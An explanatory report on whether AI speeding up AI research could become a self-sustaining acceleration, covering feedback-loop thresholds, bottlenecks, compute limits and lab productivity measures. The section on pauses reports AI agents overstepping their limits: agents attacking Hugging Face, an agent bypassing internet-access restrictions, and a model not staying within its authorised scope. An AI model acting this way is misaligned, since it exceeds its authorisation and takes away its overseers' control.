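Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1, and the estimates share too much data to be treated as independent. As an illustration, Li and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to the interval from 0.73 to 2.09 and got a 74% chance that r exceeds 1. They then assumed full automation, an r above 1 and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. Under those assumptions, the median time for the model to reach infinity was 17 months, but there was a 15% chance that it would take more than five years, because growth accelerates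 very slowly when r is only slightly above 1. Even a forecaster who was sure that r exceeded 1 would therefore know little about the date.

These estimates could be too high. Researchers' computing power for experiments also grew over those years, and counting it as part of research effort may lower r. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Tadepalli uses, accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They attributed a factor of 2,700 to changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 for everything else. If that remaining gain is the only part that would continue without larger training runs, r would be about 0.1.

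The estimates could also be too low. Forethought points out that efficiency figures omit many gains in what AI can do, such as those from the training that turned text predictors into useful assistants, and that these gains may have mattered more than the efficiency gains. On balance, the evidence makes an r above 1 plausible, perhaps somewhat more likely than not, but it is far from conclusive.

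### Partial automation

The equation with *E* tied to *A* describes laboratories without human researchers. For laboratories that still have them, Cunningham and colleagues derived a condition by following a small improvement around the loop. More efficient algorithms make AI more capable, which adds to research effort, which makes algorithms more efficient again. The strength of each step is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input. Growth is self-sustaining if

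returns to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

If the product is 1.2, a 1% gain in efficiency eventually leads to a further gain of 1.2%, and so on. If it is 0.5, the further gain is only 0.5%. In the fully automated case above, effort rises one for one with efficiency, so the last two terms multiply to 1 and the condition becomes r > 1.

To estimate the returns to research, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs (staff and computing power for experiments) both triple each year. The ratio of the two growth rates is therefore ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. They use the ECI to estimate how capability responds to efficiency. Across past models, the ECI score rises by about 6.5 points when training computation grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.72), or roughly 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that better algorithms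 raise the score as much as the equivalent amount of extra computation would.

Because there is almost no evidence on the middle term, they calculated how large it would have to be. The answer is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so by this calculation Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

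For comparison, they roughly estimated the actual gain. They started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies hadn't shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff later reported, in a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, that AI made them about four times as productive. If a fourfold gain is spread evenly over 16 points, each point adds ln 4 / 16, or about 9%. Multiplying the three terms gives 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56, a little over half the strength needed. Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have required about a twelvefold gain.

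Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and some of its inputs are uncertain enough that changing them could reverse the result. The table shows the effect of changing them one at a time.

| Assumption | Needed per ECI point | Estimated per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Research inputs only double each year | 10% | 9% |
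| Research inputs grow fivefold a year | 23% | 9% |
| AI makes staff twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |
| Staff time is a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 15% | 17% |

The tenfold figure comes from a 2026 estimate by Ho that covers every stage of training, whereas the threefold figure covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage. If Ho is right and research inputs only tripled, the loop has already crossed the threshold. But inputs may have more than tripled. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out because they don't know how much of total spending it represents.

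The survey figure probably overstates the strength of the loop. Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and they note that research also needs computing power, so a gain in staff productivity doesn't produce an equal gain in research. An earlier estimate put researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If staff time has the same weight in research effort, making staff four times as productive raises effort by a factor of only about 1.6, which corresponds to the 3% in the table.

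The last row should worry a forecaster reassured by the published result, because the 9% is an average over more than a year, while the condition depends on the current value. Cunningham and colleagues expect that value to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If the early points added almost nothing, the recent ones must have added more than 9% each.

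The 6.5 figure is less doubtful, though the problem that Gundlach and colleagues identified applies to it. If the benefit of better algorithms depends on the scale of training, those algorithms may not raise the ECI the way more computation does. A gain of 9% per point would be enough only if the figure were about 11.5.

The middle term can also be estimated without the survey. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if a company spends its research budget efficiently, the term equals the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers multiplied by the value of one ECI point in additional AI labour. Older data suggest that one point is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the AI. Even at 30%, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold, and at 15% even the whole budget would not be enough. This evidence is weak,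 because no laboratory publishes its share and the data are out of date, but it supports the same conclusion as the main calculation.

The analysis so far assumes that computing power is fixed. If better models also bring in revenue that buys more chips, the company has another feedback loop, and capabilities may accelerate even though the research loop is too weak to accelerate them alone.

### Efficiency and capability

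The calculations so far treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's alternative, published in October 2026, AI research consists of many different tasks, and AI can do only some of them. "Capability" here means the share of tasks that AI can do, and "efficiency" means how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

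With chips and human staff fixed, neither efficiency nor capability improvements are enough alone. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the work still has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks, but the same chips supply no more AI labour in total, so each task gets less. Tadepalli concludes that returns to research must be above 1 for both, and that the lower of the two returns determines the eventual growth rate.

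The returns for efficiency are its growth rate divided by that of research staff, 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and credits 46% of that growth to better algorithms rather than more computation. From the lengths of the tasks in METR's test suite, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. This gives returns of 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold.

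Both figures are very uncertain. Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs at random from their plausible ranges. Efficiency passed its test in 56% of the draws and capability in 85%, but both passed in only 49%. Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not the probability of self-sustaining acceleration, because it depends on the chosen ranges and on a model that leaves out computing power for experiments. The more useful finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. Uncertainty about its growth rate also mattered more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined. No draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth passed both tests, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

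The capability figure looks too high. Taken literally, it implies that the work only humans can do has been shrinking by more than 90% a year, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that people still direct the research in laboratories. METR chose its tasks to test AI, and there is little reason to expect real research to have the same mix of task lengths. But the returns for capability could fall by half and still exceed those for efficiency, so the finding about the weaker part doesn't depend on this figure being right.

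Cunningham and colleagues' 9% against 15% is an estimate of how strong the loop is now, with people still in it. Tadepalli asks where growth would end up if AI kept taking over tasks at the recent rate. Tadepalli's result seems more favourable to an acceleration, but the two are compatible because the loop could be too weak to cause one today and become strong enough later.

### What a doubled pace implies

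A loop below the threshold can still make growth permanently faster. Suppose the loop has a strength of 0.5, and new staff raise efficiency by 1%. The more efficient AI then adds another 0.5%, which leads to a further 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. If the strength stays at *m* and outside inputs keep growing as before, efficiency eventually grows 1/(1 − *m*) times as fast as it would without the loop. That is twice as fast at a strength of 0.5, and about 2.3 times as fast at 0.56, the value implied by Cunningham and colleagues' figures.

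The faster growth lasts only as long as people keep adding staff and chips. If they stopped, each round of gains would be smaller than the last and growth would fade. The doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic's models is about what a forecaster should expect from a loop at half the necessary strength, but a stronger loop that had only recently started to have an effect could also produce it.

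Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the threshold with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the average number of people whom each infected person infects. The number for AI research is

R = χ*a*/σ

In the formula R = χ*a*/σ, *a* is how much a small improvement in AI raises research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that gets through testing and other steps into the next system, and σ (sigma) is how much harder the improvement makes further progress. Gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and shrink if it is below. Suppose an improvement could make research 10% more productive, 60% of that gain gets through, and further progress becomes 8% harder. R is then 0.6 × 10/8, or 0.75. If the company reviews AI's work more efficiently and 90% gets through, R rises to about 1.13. R can therefore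 rise above 1 without any change in the model's abilities, and while people still do the reviewing.

The formula doesn't include the overall speed of research, so more staff or chips can speed up progress without changing R. Burtsev therefore concludes that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. A loop that has just crossed the threshold may also be hard to notice, because gains can multiply only after a full development cycle. With an R of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, an initial gain would take at least 23 months to double, however many people and chips the company added.

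Forecasters who look at one company at a time could also miss the threshold. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published ideas and tools. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together their reproduction number is 1.1.

A doubled pace therefore doesn't show by itself that the loop has crossed the threshold. A forecaster has to measure the loop's strength separately, over several generations of models. In the terms of Cunningham and colleagues, this means estimating how much research effort each new ECI point adds and whether the returns to research are falling. By late 2026 no laboratory had published figures that would let outsiders calculate either with any confidence.

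## What could end an acceleration, and how it would show

Cunningham and colleagues point out that a feedback loop strong enough to keep growth accelerating could later weaken if AI gets much better at research while some other input, such as chips or training data, stays scarce. Most such limits would affect the work inside a laboratory before they affected capability scores, so a forecaster can look for early signs there. METR saw no evidence of a limit that would stop progress at Anthropic within 12 months but had no confidence in that conclusion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

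### When one part of research stays slow

AI may speed up only some of the work that goes into each improvement. If an improvement needs two kinds of work, one after the other, their times add up. With speeds *A*₁ and *A*₂ for the two kinds of work, the overall speed *A* follows from

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

Suppose that each improvement takes half a month of coding and half a month of experiments. Both speeds are then 2, and the laboratory makes one improvement a month, so *A* is 1. If AI doubles the speed of coding, 1/*A* becomes 1/4 + 1/2, and *A* rises to 1.33. A second doubling raises it to 1.6 and a third to 1.78. Infinitely fast coding would only raise it to 2, because the experiments would still take half a month.

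In practice both parts would probably improve, but at different rates. The table uses assumed doubling times of six months for coding speed and two years for experiment speed.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding speed | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
| Experiment speed | 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 5.7 | 8 |
| Overall speed | 1 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 7.9 |
| Overall growth during the year | | 109% | 70% | 52% | 45% |

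If both speeds had doubled every two years, overall growth would have been 41% a year throughout. Faster coding raises it to 109% in the first year, after which it drifts back towards 41%. The acceleration fades even though coding keeps improving at its new rate.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that spent about ten weeks on research into neural network design. Training runs and waiting for chips took up roughly 90% of that time, and the agent's own activity took up the rest. An infinitely fast agent would have finished only about a week sooner, although a better one might have needed fewer experiments.

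People can also be the bottleneck if AI can't choose research directions or judge results well enough to work without them. A bottleneck may not last, because a laboratory can move staff and chips to wherever work is piling up. Forecasters can track whether waiting times are growing. If finished code waits longer for review, or experiments wait longer for chips, faster AI is adding less to the overall pace than it seems to.

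### Computing power for experiments

Laboratories often devote much of their computing power to experiments. If AI supplied any number of researchers but the supply of chips stayed the same, progress would depend on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Perhaps good researchers can design more informative experiments or learn what they need from small ones. Sceptics reply that researchers eventually have to test an idea at large scale.

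Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits output. Suppose chips and researchers start with equal weight, and AI multiplies research labour by 100 while the chips stay fixed. With a σ of 2, effective research effort rises about 30-fold. With a σ of 0.5, which gives the same kind of formula as the coding example, it doesn't quite double.

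Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ using data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They specified the model in two ways and got opposite answers.

Their baseline specification treats computing power itself as the input. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies bought so much more computing power that its share of their spending grew. This gives a σ of 2.58, which would make chips and researchers good substitutes.

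In the alternative specification, the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading models. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing power was getting cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't replace experiments with researchers. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which the model doesn't allow, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

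If σ is above 1, full automation leads to an explosion whenever returns to research are high enough, as in the models without a computing limit. If σ is below 1, it does so only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this condition implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

Neither estimate is strong evidence. Together they rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The alternative is the weaker one, because Whitfill and Wu had a single figure for how a company divides its computing between research and training, a ratio of 1 to 3 at OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they admit that this estimate "could be badly wrong". The baseline is also doubtful, because adding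 the size of training runs to the regression completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if raw computing power were the right input.

Newer evidence suggests that AI can get more out of each experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight research problems and let each design its own experiments, while a separate AI wrote the code. Human experts worked under the same conditions, with up to 40 hours of computation on one processor. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert attempts with 2.3 times less computation (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). This advantage had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

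If that held in real laboratories, a shortage of chips would matter much less. However, Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results. They also found no acceleration in the models' final scores, which doubled about every 14.6 months relative to the experts throughout, even though the models needed less and less computation to match the experts' results.

A forecaster could tell from a laboratory's own records that computing power was limiting its progress. The records would show the laboratory running many more AI researchers, while its improvements increased only in line with the chips it gave to experiments.

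### Running out of easy improvements

AI might also find the improvements within its reach and then run out. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. A person is slower but can reach all of them. The share of apples left on the tree is

λe^(−*r*_H *x*_H − *r*_A *x*_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−*r*_H *x*_H)

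Here λ is the share within the agent's reach, *x*_H and *x*_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and *r*_H and *r*_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The left-hand term covers the low apples, which both people and agents can pick, and the right-hand term covers the high ones.

Suppose there are 100 possible improvements, an agent can reach 30 of them, and it finds those ten times as fast per dollar as a person would (*r*_A = 1 and *r*_H = 0.1, with spending in millions of dollars). After $1 million, the agent has found 19 and people would have found about 10. After about $3.4 million, both totals are about 29. After $5 million, the agent is just short of 30 while people would have found 39, and spending another $5 million on the agent would add almost nothing.

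The best plan is to spend about $1.35 million on the agent and then go back to paying people, because after that point a dollar achieves more when spent on them. Progress then continues at the old human rate from a better starting point. Each new generation of AI gives another such jump because it can find improvements that the previous one couldn't. Cunningham and Shetty say the jumps can sustain an acceleration only if each doubling of an agent's time horizon leads to more than one doubling in the next generation. That depends on how many undiscovered improvements are just beyond what present models can find.

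METR (July 2026) tested this idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026, through 82 records.

METR first estimated what progress costs when people do the work. Two leading contributors estimated that they had spent about 140 hours on six of their records, which together brought a 9.8% improvement. Combined with an AI model's estimates for all the records, this suggested that each 1% improvement takes people roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then set six AI models to work without human help, starting from record 78, each with a budget of up to $10,000 for running costs and experiments. METR defines a model's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the model and a person would achieve the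 same improvement.

The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR ran the programs again. Claude Opus 4.8 made the largest real improvement, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 made one of about 1%. People had put an estimated $250,000 worth of work into the contest, so METR concluded that AI working alone had made little difference. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and he called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs". By contrast, Muon, a training method that people invented for the contest, cut the time by 21% and has since been used to train very large models.

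The results fit the apple-picking model fairly well, but they are less bad for AI than they look. Opus 4.8's horizon would rise to $14,400 if a 1% improvement cost people $10,000 and fall to $120 if it cost them $1,000. Agents also spent 70–90% of most budgets on experiments because METR had given them constant access to 32 processors, which the agents probably used wastefully. The test didn't cover people working with AI, which is how laboratories mostly use it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* adds that METR hadn't tested the newer Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5.

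People weren't running out of ideas either. Each 1% improvement cost about the same as the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. METR found this surprising and doubted it would hold over a wider range. One contributor said the bottleneck had been ideas rather than computing power, though we'd expect that for a model that trains in two minutes.

Repeating the test with each new model would show whether the easy improvements were running out, provided each run started from a version of the program that no AI had worked on. If newer agents levelled off at about the same point as older ones, the amount they could improve the program would have stopped growing. Total progress is a poorer guide, because frequent releases could make separate jumps look like a smooth curve.

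### Gains that depend on scale

Better algorithms may bring most of their benefit only in very large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much extra computation it needed. Most of the changes since 2017 each reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. They then trained models of several sizes, with at most 29 million parameters, to compare the transformer with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, from about 8 times less computation at a modest standard of performance to 29 times less at a higher one. Extrapolating to a run of about 1.3 × 10²² calculations, which was on trend for notable models in 2023, gives a factor of 352.

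Their revised total for 2012 to 2023 is a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency, about half the figure Tadepalli used. Scale-dependent gains still make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. These gains come from just two changes, the transformer and a better rule for dividing computation between model size and the amount of training data.

If this is right, part of the past growth in efficiency came from larger budgets. A company that switched from LSTMs to transformers and discovered nothing else would still have seen its advantage over LSTMs grow every year, as long as it kept training bigger models. If its training runs stopped getting bigger, the advantage would stop growing. AI could then speed up the search for better algorithms and still produce less progress than the historical trend suggests.

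Scale could also make good ideas harder to recognise. If AI agents test thousands of ideas in small experiments, they may reject one that would have worked in a large run. Gundlach and colleagues allow for algorithms that do worse at small scale and better at large scale. In that case, small, fast experiments would be a poor substitute for large, slow ones. Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic estimate implies something close to this.

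The evidence for this limit comes from a long extrapolation. No one trained an LSTM at 2023 scale, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might have narrowed the gap. Their study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and the tools around a model, where much of the recent progress has happened. A laboratory could check for this limit by testing its new algorithms at several scales to see whether gains in small runs still predict gains in large ones. Outsiders would have to wait until training runs grew more slowly, then see whether efficiency gains slowed too.

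### Training data

Models also need good data to learn from, and a shortage could hold capabilities back even if algorithms kept improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite work on both sides. Anson Ho and colleagues argue that most algorithmic progress has the same effect as more data. If so, a shortage is unlikely to stop progress.

AI could also write its own training material. *AutoDataBench* (2026) compared five AI agents that wrote training tasks. Including failed attempts, each usable task cost between $4.81 and $27.69. At those prices, a million tasks would cost about $5 million to $28 million, which a leading laboratory could easily afford. Quality is a more serious problem than cost, because the agents' scores were low, from 0.097 to 0.184. Spending more didn't reliably help, since one agent cost 2.3 times as much as another with nearly the same score.

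Choosing data well can itself produce progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older collections of web text differed in training efficiency by no more than a factor of three, while the developers of a newer collection claimed a tenfold gain. The evidence that data will end the acceleration is therefore weak. It would get stronger if models trained on AI-written tasks kept improving on similar tasks but stopped improving on new tasks written by people.

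### The length of each round

An improvement can't help with further research until someone has trained, tested and adopted the system that contains it. Li and colleagues showed that any such fixed delay rules out infinite growth in finite time, although progress can still accelerate. Ord reaches the same conclusion by looking at separate rounds of improvement. If no round can be shorter than some minimum, only a finite number fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

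The amount each round adds can still grow. Suppose each round takes six months and adds the square of the current capability. A system that starts at 1 goes to 2, then 6, then 42, and reaches 1,806 after two years. Its growth rate keeps rising even though the rounds never get shorter.

If every round of improvement brings the same proportional gain, growth can accelerate only while the rounds get shorter. Suppose each round doubles efficiency, and successive rounds take eight months, four, two and one. If their length kept halving, infinitely many rounds would fit into 16 months. If no round can take less than a month, efficiency doubles every month from then on, so growth stays faster than before but stops accelerating. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds could become arbitrarily short, and expects that faster-than-exponential growth would probably end when they stopped shrinking.

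Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October 2026, according to The Indian Express. The models finished a month or two apart, but the work on them may have overlapped, and forecasters can't tell from the dates how much each model helped with the next. They need to know both the length of each round of development and the gain from it, because rounds that stop getting shorter suggest the end of an acceleration only if the gains have also stopped growing.

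### Progress on tasks that are easy to check

Developers train models to solve problems whose answers a computer can check, as Salvaggio pointed out, but research also involves questions that are slow or expensive to settle. METR notes that testing whether a new training algorithm works on a leading model may take millions of dollars' worth of computation. A NanoGPT run takes under two minutes, though random variation makes several runs necessary.

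Mathematics is an example of how far AI can progress when results are easy to check. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, many with proofs that a computer can verify. Li and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error, and they caution against counting each manuscript as an independent breakthrough. Forecasters can learn little from such fast progress about how well AI would choose a direction for a year of research.

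Recent measurements could overstate the acceleration. According to Infobae, METR acknowledges that the index it used for Anthropic covers tasks that are easy to verify and might exaggerate the real improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The switch to reasoning models happened only once, so growth could slow again if developers have already gained most of the benefit, much as *METR Time Horizons* predicted for reinforcement learning.

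The acceleration will fade if AI research needs the skills that are hard to check, because those skills will become the slow part. If research doesn't need them, AI could keep getting better at improving AI while its other abilities lagged behind. In both cases, a company's internal models would keep gaining on research benchmarks while broader tests hardly moved. To tell the two cases apart, a forecaster would have to see whether the pace of research itself was still rising.

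### Pauses, power shortages and regulation

Progress can also slow because someone decides to slow it. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face. After the attack, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September, another agent got past restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training of its most capable models that involved tool use (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

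In the data, these pauses could easily look like a technical limit. Suppose a forecaster thinks six months of flat scores are 80% likely if AI has reached a plateau and 10% likely if it hasn't. Flat scores would have a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of a plateau. But if the company wasn't training models during those months, its scores would have been flat either way, so the ratio is about 1. The reason for the pause may even be evidence against a plateau. For example, a company is more likely to stop training because its agents are breaking out of their restrictions if those agents are becoming more capable. A forecaster who mistook that pause for a technical limit would update in the wrong direction.

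The same goes for models that a company decides not to release. In September OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). A chart of public models would have a gap there, although the model exists.

A long pause should still lower a forecast of what AI will be able to do by a given date, but it isn't evidence that the feedback loop has weakened. A forecaster can distinguish a pause from a weakened loop by dividing progress by the time or computation actually spent on research. A pause lowers total progress but leaves this ratio roughly unchanged, while most technical limits lower both. After a pause, growth should also resume at something like its earlier pace.

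A call for a slowdown doesn't mean that one is happening. Scripps News reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry on 12 September to slow down. He did so midway through the assessment in which METR found that his company's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

Regulation may work like a pause if it forbids or delays certain training runs, or it may only slow companies' use of finished models. A power shortage is harder to classify because its cause lies outside AI research, but it limits the number of chips that laboratories can run and so could bring on the computing and scale limits described above. It would also be an unusually good test of whether an acceleration is self-sustaining. Lasting faster growth depends on a growing supply of chips and staff, so it should slow if that supply stops growing, while a self-sustaining acceleration should, by definition,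 continue.

### Observations that separate the three futures

In the table, "expected" means that the observation would be likely in that future. The observation in the bottom row is about equally likely in every future, so it doesn't help forecasters tell which future they are in.

| Observation | Fading acceleration | Lasting faster growth | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains per unit of research computation fall over several generations of models | Expected | Possible, if computing power grows fast enough to compensate | Not expected |
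| Code and experiments wait ever longer for review or chips | Expected | Possible | Not expected for long |
| New AI agents level off at the same point as older ones on a fresh problem | Expected | Possible, if people and chips supply the growth | Not expected |
| Training rounds stop getting shorter | Expected | Expected | Possible, if the gain from each round keeps growing |
| Internal models improve while broad benchmarks do not | Expected, if research needs skills that are hard to check | Possible, in narrow skills only | Possible, in narrow skills only |
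| The pace stays at about double for several more years | Not expected | Expected | Not expected, because the pace should keep rising |
| Growth slows after a power shortage stops the supply of chips from growing | Expected | Expected | Not expected |
| Growth keeps speeding up while staff and computing power stay fixed | Not expected for long | Not expected | Expected |
| Scores stay flat while a company pauses training | Expected | Expected | Expected |

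## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Most of the observations that could distinguish the three futures would have to come from inside AI laboratories. Laboratories mostly publish figures on code, staff productivity and the use of AI agents, none of which directly measures capability growth. Code adds to capability growth only if someone uses it to run experiments, some of those experiments produce improvements, and the improvements make the next model more capable. Part of any speed-up can be lost at each step, so measures of later steps generally deserve more weight.

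### Code

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026, but this share is only distantly related to capability growth. Anthropic counts the lines in its production codebase that it can trace to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because the tracing has gaps and other software produced some of the remaining lines. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. Neither figure measures speed. If Claude wrote exactly what engineers would have written, and took just as long, its share could reach 100% without research getting any faster.

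Output per engineer is slightly better evidence. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. The number had been flat for four years before it began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and it climbed faster in 2026. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because line counts don't measure quality.

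If engineers had written the remaining fifth of the lines by hand, the two figures would mean that each was writing 1.6 times as much as in 2024 (8 × 0.2). Yet one employee reported having written no code for about five months. Presumably most of that fifth was code Anthropic couldn't trace or that other software generated.

Code has become easier to produce elsewhere too. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded about a billion commits (saved sets of code changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, a yearly rate about 14 times as high. Software is unlikely to have been improving 14 times as fast.

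### Self-reports and controlled trials

The fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 people across its research teams. The question was about the kinds of projects respondents would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work that was worth doing only because of AI. Anthropic finds the answer plausible but thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

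*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) warns that people giving such answers may overestimate a tool because it is new, or underestimate it once they take its help for granted. They may also leave out a task that AI has taken over completely, because they no longer think of it as part of their job.

METR checked impressions of this kind in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

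That result can't be applied to the models of late 2026, but the developers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5, which is still a reason to discount self-reports. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their true uplift was about 2.7, though there is no reason to expect the same factor in a different setting.

In METR's follow-up, which began later in 2025, developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, although both uncertainty ranges included zero. But between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial therefore probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR thought the true speed-up was likely to be larger. This problem will get worse as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work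 without it.

Chan and colleagues suggest comparing three groups on the same research tasks: people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. If AI alone did as well as the mixed teams, people would be adding little. But even a perfect trial would measure only how quickly its own tasks get done, and something else might be holding up a laboratory's research.

### Work that agents do

OpenAI measures how much work it gives to agents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. As recently as June 2026, agents had put in less effort than people. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than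 $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to about $150,000 and $1.75 million, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower.

These figures measure effort, as does the hundredfold rise in the share of OpenAI's research computing that goes to coding agents. An agent that repeats a failed experiment adds as much to them as one that finds an improvement. The number of experiments per active experimenter measures research more directly, and it reached a record in August. But OpenAI said the rise coincided with greater use of Codex, its coding agent, and with more computing power, so it is unclear how much of the rise the agents caused.

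Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by another copy of Claude, rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up the same program, which trains a small language model. Clark's *Automating AI Research* lists average speed-ups of 2.9 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 16.5 times for Opus 4.5 in November, 30 times for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 52 times for Mythos Preview in April. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

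But in METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, the later Claude Opus 4.8 achieved an improvement of only about 1.5%. The difference between the programs probably explains more of this gap than the difference between the models, because dozens of contributors had already improved the NanoGPT program, while Anthropic's starting code had plenty of room for improvement. Anthropic warns against reading 52 as a real-world training speed-up. A laboratory's own training code is probably more like the NanoGPT program, because its engineers have spent years improving it.

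Agents were also still behind people on PostTrainBench, which tests how well they can improve small language models through further training. According to Clark, the best agents scored between 25% and 28% in April 2026. Versions trained by the small models' own developers scored 51%.

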